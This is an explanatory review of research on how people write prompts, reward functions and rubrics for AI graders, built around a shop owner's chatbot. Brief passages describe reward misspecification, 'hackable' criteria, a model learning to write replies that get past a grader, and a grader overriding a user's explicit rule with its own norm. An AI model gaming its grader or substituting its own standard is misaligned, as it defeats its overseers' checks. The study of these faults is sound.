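Prompting clearly did best on recall and F1, but it had no advantage in accuracy. Participants wanted to remove 35 of their 100 comments on average, so prompts, whose recall was 0.232 higher than that of rules, caught about eight more unwanted comments. Since accuracy was practically the same, prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that the participant wanted to keep. Whether this is an improvement depends on which mistake bothers the channel's owner more.

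Prompted filters also improved quickly, reaching 95% of their peak F1 within five minutes on average. After that, participants made fewer changes and gained little from them. Recall continued to rise for a few more minutes, but precision stalled early. Wang and colleagues connect this with how participants revised their prompts. Participants tended to add new categories of unwanted comments and seldom made an existing category more specific, which many found harder.

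The arithmetic of such a filter explains why adding categories doesn't help precision much. The filter removes a comment if any category matches it, so a new category can catch more comments but can't rescue one that another category has wrongly removed. Suppose a filter removes $R$ comments, of which $T$ are unwanted, and a new category removes $r$ more, of which $t$ are unwanted. Precision rises only if

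$$\frac{t}{r} > \frac{T}{R}.$$

For example, a filter might remove 30 comments, 18 of them unwanted, for a precision of 0.6. If a new category removes ten more, six of them unwanted, recall rises from 18 to 24 of the 35 unwanted comments, and precision stays at 0.6. The filter now removes 16 comments by mistake, the original 12 and four new ones.

Some participants tried to make their categories more precise but couldn't. One wanted GPT-4 to distinguish mild insults from seriously harmful attacks, and another, threats from any use of the words "shoot" or "kill". One filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best", which baffled the person who wrote the filter. Another participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt, but the filter still let it through.

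When descriptions failed, participants in Wang's study borrowed from the other two methods. They listed exact words to remove, such as "stupid, dumb, idiots", or added comments as examples of what to keep and remove. Participants in the BotDesigner study, by contrast, were reluctant to use examples. The interface may explain the difference, since Wang's prompt form had spaces for examples and encouraged people to fill them in.

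Participants did not clearly prefer prompting to the other methods, even though their prompts had higher F1 scores. They found labeling easiest when they recognized unwanted comments on sight but couldn't say what made them unwanted, and prompting easiest when they already had a clear and fairly general preference.

### Experts tune rewards by trial and error too

Specialists have some of these habits too. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how people write reward functions, the formulas that assign points to an AI system's behavior during reinforcement learning. Their 30 participants were mostly graduate students at US research universities who had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research.

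Participants had to train a simulated creature on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was for the creature to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants chose a numerical reward for each of four states (hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither), as well as the learning algorithm and its settings.

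Most participants (83%) gave higher numbers to whichever of the four conditions they thought were better. This can produce the wrong behavior because a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time. One participant assigned −1 to being both hungry and thirsty, −0.35 to being only thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry and 1 to being neither. Under these numbers, the best strategy is to stand at the water and drink forever. The creature collects 0.3 at every step there, whereas on a trip to the food it could become thirsty and then lose a point at almost every step until it gets back.

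53% of participants submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. Many of these functions worked when food and water were close together but failed when they were far apart, so testing only the close arrangements could hide the error.

Booth and colleagues also looked for rewards that participants had tuned to one learner. They took the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest arrangement, and retrained agents on every function those participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an abandoned function clearly outperformed the submitted one with at least one of the algorithms. One participant's abandoned function scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm, while the function that replaced it scored 1,031.

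The 68% figure depends on a generous definition. An abandoned function needed to win with only one of three algorithms, by 20,000 points over 5,000 training episodes, or an average of four more well-fed steps per 200-step episode. The computer experiments in the same paper provide stronger evidence. Across 5,196 reward functions, the ranking under one setting of a learning algorithm had little relation to the ranking under another.

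These participants were choosing numbers for a creature on a grid, which is very different from describing a good reply to a customer. But the mistake doesn't seem limited to experts or to grids. Booth and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts giving feedback to a learning system also judged each moment separately and largely ignored how rewards accumulate.

### What newer models have changed

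Newer models can compensate for some poor prompting. In a workshop described in *Educating future engineers about LLMs* (2026), engineering students wrote prompts for navigation tasks. In the first task, 18.7% of runs with a non-reasoning model were free of penalties, compared with 55.7% for a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Nearly half of the prompts for the non-reasoning model spelled out a route the student had planned. The students seem to have written separate prompts for the two models, so differences between the prompts may explain part of the gap. The students changed their approach after the instructor explained which model needed step-by-step guidance, which suggests that people can learn this quickly when told.

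A better model can work out how to do a task, but it still needs to be told what the user wants. In *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* (2026), a survey with an optional question about difficulties, the most common answer was that the output didn't match what the student had meant. This appeared in 40.0% of comments, compared with 23.3% for trouble formulating prompts. One student complained of describing things in great detail and still not being understood. Only 12.8% of respondents commented, and people with complaints may have been more likely to do so, so the figures don't show how widespread the problem is.

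*How to Ask the AI* (2026), a review of prompting from the user's perspective, also reports that users are unsure how long a prompt should be and what information it must contain, and that they rely mostly on trial and error. The review takes these difficulties from earlier user studies, so it is stronger evidence that researchers still consider them unsolved than that users still have them with the latest models.

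Habits may also outlast the models that produced them. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 chat sessions from 7,955 users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated what users asked for from how they phrased it. Users settled on a limited set of phrases within a few sessions and kept using them for very different tasks. Phrases from a user's early sessions were 5 to 50 times as likely to recur. Users experimented again after switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so the habits were not permanent.

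The chat logs can't show that early experience caused later habits, because people may have preferred a certain way of writing from the start. They also can't show whether other phrases would have worked better than the familiar ones. People who have found an adequate way to ask have little reason to look for a better one.

The later studies still find that people struggle to get a model to apply a subtle distinction and to improve a prompt after the first few minutes. The evidence that people generalize from single cases is older, and nobody seems to have repeated the BotDesigner task with a 2026 model. Even if people still generalize this way, it would cause fewer problems with a more reliable model.

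### From prompts to grader criteria

The habit most likely to carry over is adding new items rather than refining old ones, because Wang's participants were already writing something close to grader criteria. Each of their prompts described a fault, and GPT-4 decided whether a comment had it. If the shop owner's criterion against false promises also penalizes the harmless phrase "we'll sort this out for you", she may well leave that criterion unchanged and add another for the next fault she notices. The consequences would differ somewhat, because a weighted rubric adds up verdicts instead of letting a single match decide the outcome, but the new criterion still wouldn't correct the old one's mistakes.

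The habit of judging from single cases should carry over to writing criteria too, and could mislead the deployer more there. After she changes a criterion, a new reply may get a different score because the chatbot replied differently or because the grader judged differently, whereas when she changes a prompt and reads a new reply, only the chatbot's behavior can vary. She could avoid this confusion by saving a set of replies and grading the same ones before and after each change. BotDesigner offered its users a similar check, but they rarely ran it, so a tool for deployers would probably have to run it automatically.

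The owner also seems likely to reword a criterion when it actually lacks information. If the grader keeps approving a free replacement that the shop doesn't offer, she might change "solves the customer's problem" to "properly solves the customer's problem" instead of giving the grader a list of the shop's real promises. The students at least knew that their programs had failed, because the platform ran tests that somebody else had written. The owner has no such outside test, so she may see no reason to revise her criteria when the grader gives a high score.

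It is less certain that she would fit her criteria to one model, as Booth's experts did with their rewards. She might stop revising once her current chatbot's scores look right to her. Her criteria would then cover that chatbot's faults but might miss those of its successor. This seems plausible, but researchers have not tested it with non-experts or with plain-language criteria.

Habits from talking to people could have mixed effects when writing for a grader. Politeness is probably harmless, but expecting the grader to know how the shop works, as an employee would after a week, causes problems. The shop owner also may not benefit from improvements in newer models if her product uses a small, fast model for grading.

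Non-experts might write more complete criteria than prompts. A criterion can describe a fault in a reply the writer has just read, while a prompt asks for something that doesn't exist yet, and many people find it easier to say what is wrong with a text than to specify a good one. No experiment described here has the same people write both for the same task, which would test this directly.

The largest gap in the evidence is what happens once a model is trained on the criteria. A model trained on the shop owner's criteria might learn to write replies that get past them. Wang's experiment didn't test this, because the comments were written before participants built their filters.

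## Faults of wording, bundling and weighting in written criteria

Some faults in a rubric are visible from its text alone. Education researchers have studied these faults for decades in teachers' marking schemes, which, like the shop owner's rubric, turn a piece of writing into a score.

### Reliability and content validity

A rubric is reliable if different graders, or the same grader on different occasions, use it to give the same work the same score. Without a rubric, agreement can be poor. *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing* (Rezaei and Lovorn, 2010) describes an earlier experiment in which 100 teachers gave the same essay scores from 60 to the upper 90s out of 100.

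Guidance for teachers from Ohio State University distinguishes consensus, where graders give the same score, from consistency, where their scores rise and fall together. The two AI graders that Rao and Callison-Burch compared were consistent but fell short of consensus. If the shop owner sets a pass mark, the same work could pass with one such grader and fail with the other.

A rubric has content validity if its criteria support the conclusion that people draw from the score. If the owner reads 0.9 as "we served this customer well", her criteria have to cover what good service involves, in about the right proportions, and not much else. A criterion can be reliable without measuring good service. Any two graders will agree on whether a reply is under 120 words, but a customer with a complicated problem may need a reply of 150.

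Grant Wiggins, an American assessment specialist, proposed a quick test of validity, which appears in Jay McTighe's *Making Assessment Meaningful with Rubrics* (2024). If a student can score highly on every criterion and still do the task badly, the criteria are wrong. The owner's rubric fails this test because the reply that promised a free replacement the shop doesn't offer could earn 10 out of 10.

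### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Wiggins's test can reveal that something is wrong, but the owner also needs to know what to fix. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) list nine faults, called the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. They built the list from 85 rubrics, some written by human experts and some by AI models. Three experts wrote open-ended critiques of the first batch, GPT-5.2 grouped the critiques into candidate faults, and the experts revised the list over four rounds, until further rubrics revealed no new faults.

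Subjective language, ungrounded verification and non-atomic criteria make a rubric less reliable, and the other six faults reduce its content validity.

| Fault | Faulty version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Is polite" | "Does not blame, mock or lecture the customer" |
| Ungrounded verification | "States the refund policy correctly" | "If the customer asks about a refund, says that the shop refunds in full within 30 days of purchase" |
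| Non-atomic | "Is polite, accurate and brief" | Three separate criteria |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about promises | "Promises only what is on the attached list" |
| Rigid | "Opens with 'We are so sorry to hear that'" | "Acknowledges the problem if the customer reports one" |
| Redundant | "Is polite" and "Is courteous" | One of the two |
| Hackable | "Offers at least three solutions" | "Offers a solution that fits the fault the customer described" |
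| Misaligned | "Recommends another product" | "Recommends a product only if the customer asks for one" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Politeness 4, solving the problem 1 | Politeness 1, solving the problem 4 |

The owner knows that customers have 30 days, but her refund criterion, which looks like her most precise one, doesn't give the grader that number. If the chatbot had told the customer with the leaking kettle that she had 60 days, the grader would have had nothing to check this against. Aich and colleagues call a criterion ungrounded if it requires a factual check without supplying the answer, a source or a procedure. Politeness has no answer to look up, so a criterion like "is polite" needs examples or rules that show the grader what counts.

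Bundling several requirements into one criterion can cause large swings in the score. Suppose the owner merges accuracy about refunds, politeness and brevity into one criterion worth 8 points and keeps 2 points for solving the problem. A reply that does everything well except that it is too long, at 130 words, scores 1.0 if the grader passes it on the merged criterion despite its length and 0.2 if not. With four separate criteria, the same reply scores 0.8.

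A redundant criterion indirectly changes how much the others count. If the owner adds "is courteous" with a weight of 2, manners account for 4 points out of 12, or 33% of the score instead of 20%. Solving the customer's problem drops from 20% to 17%, although she didn't change its weight. Aich and colleagues don't count two criteria as redundant just because one depends on the other. "Says that the customer can return the kettle" and "explains how to return it" are related, but a reply can meet the first without the second, as the original kettle reply did.

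Fixing one fault can introduce another. "Does not blame, mock or lecture the customer" is easier to judge than "is polite", but a cold, one-line reply would pass. If the owner then requires the customer's name and the words "thank you", graders will agree almost perfectly, but a chatbot can meet the criterion without being pleasant. Lind Pantzare's *Interrater reliability without external control* describes the same tension in school tests, where tightly constrained questions and detailed scoring rules make graders agree more but can leave out complex skills. CLASS's *Rubrics & Scoring Criteria* (1997) advises teachers to judge work by its central features rather than by whatever is easiest to see or count.

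### Can a model find these faults?

Aich and colleagues tested whether the faults leave measurable traces. They took 60 weighted rubrics written by human experts, half for professional work tasks from the GDPval benchmark and half for command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. They then inserted one type of fault at a time into about a quarter, half or three quarters of the criteria, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for most of the rewriting. This produced 720 faulty rubrics covering eight of the nine faults, and they tested weighting separately.

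GPT-5.5 helped to score the original and damaged rubrics on 17 measures, such as the number of criteria, how relevant they were to the task and how much they overlapped. One important measure was the content validity ratio, which psychologists have used since the 1970s. Each member of a panel votes on whether a criterion is essential. If $n$ of $N$ members say yes, the ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}.$$

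On a panel of five, a criterion gets 1 if everyone considers it essential, 0.2 if three do and −1 if nobody does.

Most of the faults left a recognizable pattern. Making criteria hackable caused the largest fall in the average content validity ratio, and the fall grew with the share of criteria affected. A simple statistical classifier used the changes in the 17 measures to name the inserted fault. On the 480 rubrics with about half their criteria damaged, it was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 56.7% of the time when asked to name the fault, if any, in each of these rubrics and the 60 originals.

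The comparison favors the classifier, because it had information on how each damaged rubric differed from its original, while Claude saw only one rubric at a time. That information makes some faults easy to identify. If the number of criteria has gone up, some have been duplicated, and if it has gone down, some have been deleted or merged. The shop owner has no perfect original to compare with, so she can't tell from a list of four criteria that there should be a fifth. The 75.0% therefore shows that the measures carry information about faults, but it doesn't predict how well a tool would diagnose her rubric.

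Claude's result is closer to what the owner would see if she asked a model to check her criteria. Claude labeled only 18% of the original rubrics sound, and it missed ungrounded verification in all 60 rubrics that had it. It also labeled far too many rubrics misaligned, and only a third of those labels were correct. Some apparent false alarms may have been justified, since the experts' originals could have had faults of their own. Even so, the owner should expect many doubtful warnings, and she can't assume that a model will flag her refund criterion when it lacks the actual policy.

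Scoring each criterion separately can also mislead. When the researchers merged pairs of criteria, the rubric's average relevance score rose because each merged criterion touched on more of the task. A tool that optimized criteria for this measure would end up bundling them.

### How much a reply can keep after failing at what matters

Weighting faults are easy to miss because every criterion can look fine. When Aich and colleagues moved weight from essential to inessential criteria without changing any words, 16 of their 17 measures showed no significant change. They therefore propose a separate measure called failure score retention. It is the highest score a reply can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. If all weights are positive, and $C$ is the set of core criteria,

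$$\text{FSR} = 1 - \min_{i \in C} \frac{w_i}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose the shop owner's core criteria are following the refund policy and solving the customer's problem. The first is worth 4 of the 10 points and the second is worth 2, so a reply that fails the first can still score up to 0.6, and a reply that fails the second can score up to 0.8. Failure score retention is the larger of the two, 0.8, the same score the kettle reply earned.

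No pass mark can fix this, because solving the problem has the same weight as being polite or brief. A pass mark of 0.85 would reject the kettle reply, but it would also reject a helpful reply of 121 words. In a direct comparison, the useless kettle reply would win, with 0.8 against 0.6 for a reply that solves the problem but is curt and slightly too long.

| Rubric | Core weights | Other weights | Failure score retention |
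|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 2 | 2, 2 | 0.80 |
| With a criterion against false promises | 4, 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 0.85 |
| Original, reweighted | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 0.60 |
| Reweighted, with the promise criterion | 4, 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 0.71 |

Adding the promise criterion repairs an omission, but it also reduces how much of the score a response loses for leaving the problem unsolved, so the owner should reconsider all her weights whenever she adds a criterion. Even with the best weights, failure score retention can't be lower than $1 - 1/k$ for $k$ core criteria, because the one with the least weight can have at most $1/k$ of the total. This limit is 0.67 for three core criteria and 0.9 for ten.

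The average of 0.95 that Aich and colleagues report for the experts' rubrics is less alarming than it sounds, because those rubrics seem to have averaged about 15 criteria. If all 15 were core and had equal weights, the figure would already be 0.93. An owner who can't accept a failure on a particular point needs a different kind of rule, such as giving the whole reply zero if it makes a false promise.

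### Did the experts really weight their rubrics backwards?

For each rubric, Aich and colleagues calculated the correlation between the experts' own weights and the panel's votes on which criteria were essential. They could do this for 48 of the 60 rubrics, because in the other 12 the panel had rated every criterion the same. In 10 of the 48, the correlation was negative, so fewer panel members tended to consider the heavier criteria essential. As an extreme example, the shop owner might give politeness 4 points, brevity 3, the refund policy 2 and solving the problem 1. A friendly, short reply that was wrong about refunds and solved nothing would then score 0.7.

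However, GPT-5.5 played every member of the panel. It read each task and invented five specialists for it, including a medical director, a paramedic and a cardiologist for a task about emergency heart care. It then voted in the role of each. The result shows that human experts and one AI model sometimes disagreed about what was important, but not who was right. An experienced paramedic may give a lot of weight to something that a model rates as minor, because she has seen what happens when it goes wrong. The five votes also came from the same model, so they are probably less independent than votes from five people.

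Chance could explain some of the ten cases too. With about 15 criteria, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.27. The average correlation in the study was 0.195, so several negative values would be unsurprising even if all the experts were equally good at weighting.

Aich and colleagues used a second panel of two Claude models and one Gemini model to confirm that three of the inserted faults lowered the content validity ratio, but this check didn't cover the experts' weights. Having a few human specialists vote on the same criteria could settle much of the question. Until then, the ten rubrics are reasonable candidates for review, and the finding is weak evidence that a fifth of experts get their weights wrong.

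### Stated weights and revealed weights

The weights the shop owner states might also differ from the ones she uses when she judges. Judgment researchers distinguish the weights people state from those their decisions reveal. To estimate revealed weights, they typically have someone judge many cases and look for the weights that best predict the judgments.

A single choice can already reveal a conflict. Let $a_i$ be 1 if reply A meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and define $b_i$ in the same way for reply B. If the owner prefers A and her preferences follow a weighted sum, then

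$$\sum_i w_i\,(a_i - b_i) > 0.$$

Suppose reply A is polite but gets the refund policy wrong, reply B is curt but gets it right, and they are otherwise equal. The writer's stated weights favor B by 2 points. If she keeps choosing replies like A, her choices imply that she gives politeness more weight than getting the policy right.

Rezaei and Lovorn found a similar conflict in their own experiment with people grading from a rubric. They wrote two essays about economic globalization. One read well but didn't properly answer the question, and the other answered every part of it but contained 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure. Each participant graded one essay, first without a rubric and then with one. The rubric gave 10 of its 100 points to writing mechanics, 25 to organization and clarity, and 65 to understanding and sources.

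| Participants | Essay | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 education students | Polished, off target | 79.6 | 68.0 |
| 108 education students | Correct, with errors | 72.8 | 58.5 |
| 85 business students | Polished, off target | 67.8 | 58.4 |
| 72 business students | Correct, with errors | 73.1 | 59.2 |

Education students scored the polished essay higher, and the rubric widened the gap from about 7 points to 9.5. The stated weights can't easily explain this. A correct essay could earn 65 with no points for mechanics or organization, but the correct essay averaged 58.5, so its writing errors seem to have lowered its marks for content as well. The rubric also didn't lead the business students to reward the correct answer, since they gave the two essays almost the same score.

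Different people graded each essay, so part of the gap between the essays' scores could come from differences between the groups of graders. But Rezaei and Lovorn also cite research from the 1960s in which writing errors lowered an essay's score even though graders were supposed to judge only its content. An AI grader that returns a verdict on each criterion can't change the owner's weights, but it could make a related mistake by letting a reply's pleasant tone influence its verdict on accuracy.

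When the two sets of weights conflict, the owner may not know which to trust. In the essay experiment, the stated weights were the better guide, and the graders' impressions misled them. A polite reply could sway the shop owner in the same way. But she may have typed in 4 and 2 without much thought, and her choices may reflect years of dealing with customers. If she finds a conflict, she should probably look at the replies that caused it before changing any weights.

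Weights can also mislead the person who sets them, because a criterion affects the ranking of replies only if some replies meet it and others don't. If a share $p$ of replies meets a criterion with weight $w$, and the criteria are independent, that criterion contributes $w^2 p(1-p)$ to the variance of the total points.

| Criterion | Weight | Replies that meet it (invented figures) | Share of the variance |
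|---|---|---|---|
| States the refund policy correctly | 4 | 95% | 41% |
| Solves the customer's problem | 2 | 60% | 52% |
| Is polite | 2 | 99% | 2% |
| Is under 120 words | 2 | 98% | 4% |

In this example, solving the problem has half the weight of the refund policy but accounts for more of the difference between high and low scores. Politeness has little effect on that difference, despite having a fifth of the points. The owner can't know this from the rubric alone, because it depends on the replies her chatbot produces.

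### How general should a criterion be?

A criterion can be so general that it gives a grader almost no guidance. James Popham, an American expert on educational testing, complained in ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997) that many commercial rubrics described the best work as "superior", which amounts to telling teachers that really good answers are really good. The shop owner would make the same mistake by writing "gives excellent service".

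Popham also objected to criteria that fit only one task. One test showed students a cross-section of a vacuum bottle and asked which materials had to be invented before such bottles could become common. The scoring criteria concerned only that picture, so they didn't help teachers teach any wider skill. He conceded that such criteria make scoring faster and probably help graders agree, but he advised teachers to put usefulness for teaching first.

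Unlike a teacher, the owner has no students and mainly needs consistent verdicts. But she can't write new criteria for every message, so they must also be somewhat general. A practical compromise is a general criterion with the shop's facts attached, such as "applies the attached returns policy correctly". Popham's preference for three to five criteria also applies only partly. He worried that busy teachers wouldn't use a long rubric. Length is less of a problem for an AI grader, but the owner still has to write and maintain the rubric.

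Research on human graders gives some support to specific criteria. In a widely cited review, which *What Is a Rubric?* quotes, Jonsson and Svingby concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they score each criterion separately, are specific to the topic and come with examples or grader training. The owner could follow most of this advice by splitting up her criteria and giving the grader a few sample replies with the correct verdicts. Whether AI graders would benefit as much as people depends on how they interpret short criteria.

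There is less evidence about validity. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, examined 20 studies and found that work on validity mostly looked at whether the language was clear and appropriate. Clear language helps, but a criterion as clear as "is under 120 words" can still fail to measure what its writer wants. Critics of rubrics don't fill this gap either. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, found that several critics relied on anecdotes and personal experience. Popham's essay also offers examples but no data, so it illustrates bad criteria without establishing how common they are.

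### Does knowing the task protect against these faults?

Experts do seem to choose mostly relevant criteria. In the RIFT study, criteria that the simulated panel considered essential accounted for 84% of the weight in the experts' rubrics, and the weights agreed with the panel's votes slightly more often than not. The shop owner is similarly unlikely to reward something her customers don't care about, or to base a criterion on a false idea of how her shop works.

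Expertise doesn't seem to remove faults of wording. *Developing, evaluating and validating a scoring rubric for written case reports* describes a rubric for medical students' papers that needed better descriptions of good and bad work. Revising these descriptions made the rubric more reliable, but took subject experts several rounds and a lot of effort. *APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a method for training models with criteria from mathematicians and doctors. When the experts disagree with an AI grader's verdict, they consider whether the grader made a mistake, the rubric for that question was flawed, or their original criteria were defective. The last possibility suggests that the researchers expected even expert criteria to need repairs.

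Training in assessment, a different kind of expertise, didn't clearly help in the essay experiment. Rezaei and Lovorn had predicted that education students, who learn about rubrics and grading bias, would pay less attention to spelling and grammar than business students. Instead, it was the education students who gave the polished essay the higher score.

Knowing the task well may make some faults harder to notice. The art historian in Ferrari's interviews didn't think to mention that many of his photographs existed only on paper. The shop owner could easily read "states the refund policy correctly" repeatedly without noticing that the policy is missing from her rubric, because she fills in the 30 days from memory. A new employee grading replies with that rubric would have to ask what the policy is.

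## How an AI grader interprets a short criterion

An AI grader normally returns a verdict without asking the shop owner what she meant, as a new employee might. A verdict of "met" doesn't show her whether the criterion's wording was clear enough to decide the case or the grader had to choose an interpretation.

### Ambiguous and vague criteria

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes two ways a term can leave its meaning open, ambiguity and vagueness. An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings. "Harmful", for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term has one meaning with unclear limits. "Tall" is vague because no particular height makes a person tall. Many terms are both. For example, someone who takes "harmful" to mean emotionally harmful must still decide how much distress counts.

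"Solves the customer's problem" is ambiguous and vague. Suppose the customer whose kettle leaks after 45 days asks for a refund. The owner could mean that the reply should answer the customer's question, that the customer should get a working kettle or his money back, or that the chatbot should do everything the shop can do for him.

| Reply | Answers the question | Gets him a working kettle or his money | Does everything the shop can do |
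|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that refunds end after 30 days | met | unmet | unmet |
| Adds the number of the manufacturer's free repair service | met | unclear | met |
| Instead adds a promise of a free replacement, which the shop doesn't offer | met | met, if the grader believes the promise | unmet |

The three columns differ because the criterion is ambiguous. The "unclear" entry comes from vagueness. Even if the owner has chosen the middle reading, she must still decide whether a customer who has to post his kettle away and wait three weeks has had his problem solved. A reply that meets the other three criteria scores 0.8 or 1.0 depending on this verdict.

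Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for when a model settles on one of several legitimate readings, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally work out the meaning. People do this too, but a model does it at a much larger scale, and usually without a procedure for challenging the result. The model's standard can then replace the user's while the verdict looks neutral. The owner might see a score of 0.8 and conclude that her chatbot is unhelpful, when the grader had required a working kettle. A written reason for each verdict could reveal this, if she reads it.

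Defining a term can remove its ambiguity but often leaves it vague. The paper offers examples and arguments, not measurements, and it acknowledges that models often have to choose one reading to be useful. The owner wants a single score, so she may not mind the grader choosing a reading, as long as it chooses the one she had in mind.

Human experts can also disagree about how to apply a rule. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer in a Thai bar exam that reached the right conclusion and contained the relevant analysis, but didn't name the decisive section of the law. The grading rules didn't specify whether to move such an answer to a much lower tier or only deduct marks within its tier. One examiner gave it 1.0, and the other two gave it 7.0 and 8.0. Three AI graders instead lowered the answer by about one tier, which put them closer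 to the two more generous examiners.

### Errors on criteria that seem clear

Graders also make mistakes when a criterion has a definite answer. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this with human-written criteria for research reports and coding agents' work. They removed about 6% as ambiguous or unverifiable. Each of the 2,458 test items paired one criterion with one fixed output. The reports averaged about 7,100 tokens (word fragments), and the records of the coding agents' steps about 49,400. Two groups of people judged every item independently and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

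The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of satisfied criteria that a grader passes and the share of unsatisfied criteria that it fails. Guessing scores 50%.

| | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 18 graders | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Weakest grader (Llama 3.1 8B) | 51.6% | 61.7% |

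The best graders were about as accurate as people, with balanced error rates of roughly 5% on reports and 11% on coding. The researchers had selected the criteria for clarity, so error rates are probably higher for a less clear one such as "solves the customer's problem".

Many errors came from accepting partial evidence or from adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. One criterion required all the information in a report to come from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the report because the report stated the right time frame, but missed older evidence in the text.

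In another case, the criterion required a coding agent to write its messages to the user in Chinese. The user wrote in English, the agent answered in English, and the grader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed the answer because the languages matched. The rule was clear, but the grader instead applied the general norm that an assistant should use the user's language. One example can't show how often this happens, but an owner with an unusual rule, such as never offering discounts to unhappy customers, should check that the grader applies it.

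The leading graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, mostly made different mistakes, with an average overlap in errors of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. Their strictness also depended on the task. GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as compulsory in coding but accepted near-matches in reports, while Claude was more lenient on coding and stricter on reports. A deployer therefore can't assume that a grader known for being strict will apply her criteria strictly.

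### Standards that the text leaves out

Different graders can also make the same mistake. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary AI graders with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. They tested two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against small, fast models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each model graded 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion that people had already judged, using the same criterion wording and no examples.

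On rating scales, when Jev was most confident and wrong, the ordinary graders gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, even though their design is very different from Jev's. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50%.

One set of texts was essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Trained raters had scored them from 1 to 5 on six traits. For grammar, level 1 was "Errors in grammar and usage throughout" and level 2 was "Many errors in grammar and usage". Both human raters put one essay at level 2, while Jev and the three ordinary graders put it at level 1. Gemini's explanation was that almost every clause contained errors, which matched the description of level 1.

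Gemini's reading fits the wording of the description, which doesn't specify how many errors count as "throughout" rather than "many" in essays by English learners. The raters had trained on such essays, and someone who has read hundreds of them may reserve level 1 for much weaker work.

The graders were also harsher than the human raters across the whole set of essays. On grammar, Jev and the ordinary graders chose the same level as the human raters for 0.4% to 19.0% of essays, while the two human raters agreed with each other on 50.4%. When the researchers added one level to every verdict on all six traits, exact agreement rose from 13–30% to 47–60%, compared with 51.4% between the human raters. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the graders' harsher standard rather than an inability to tell better essays from worse ones. The graders came closest to the raters on cohesion, where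 the level descriptions name features a reader can identify in the text, such as transitional words.

A missing standard is a plausible explanation, but Rao and Callison-Burch proposed it after inspecting the errors and did not test whether sample essays for each level would fix them. The criterion also described level 5 as "native-like facility", which may have led the graders to compare learners with native speakers. The researchers also rounded the average of two ratings up, which accounts for part of the gap. The explanation fits Perplexity's Decider less well, because Decider received the same text and still reached 51.0% exact agreement across the six traits in one of its settings, for reasons nobody has identified.

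Human raters don't always interpret a criterion better than AI graders do. In a set of answers to general questions, two of three raters gave the top level for factual accuracy to an answer claiming that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. The AI graders marked it down, following the written criterion more closely than the human raters did.

The owner's "is polite" could fail the same way as "errors throughout". If she sells mainly to restaurant kitchens, her customers may find a one-line answer polite, while a grader might mark it down for lacking the warmth of an ordinary customer-service message. Using several graders might not reveal the difference, because they could all apply the same standard.

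### How much the prompt and scale matter

A grader receives a criterion inside a longer prompt, which also sets the scale for its answer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) varied these settings across ten reasoning models. In one task, the models rated more than 500 sentences for sentiment and more than 500 for toxicity, and the researchers compared the results with human ratings. In the other, the models used supplied correct answers to judge whether 600 answers to very difficult exam questions were right.

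| What changed | Average shift in sentiment bias (1–7 scale) | Average shift in toxicity bias (1–7 scale) | Verdicts changed, all 600 answers | Verdicts changed, 47 disputed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 4.1% | 36.5% |
| Detail in the prompt | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Rating scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | – | – |
| Reasoning effort | – | – | 2.0% | 13.5% |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of model is the main source of variation. The results for exam answers support this, but for toxicity the rating scale had a larger average effect than the model. Changing only the scale could shift a grader's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of this effect came from a scale of −3 to 3, probably because graders read zero as "neutral" instead of as a medium amount of toxicity.

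The disputed answers were those on which fewer than 90% of the tested designs agreed, which partly explains why so many of their verdicts changed. It is more informative to compare the types of change within that group, where changing the model altered about twice as many verdicts as changing the level of detail in the prompt.

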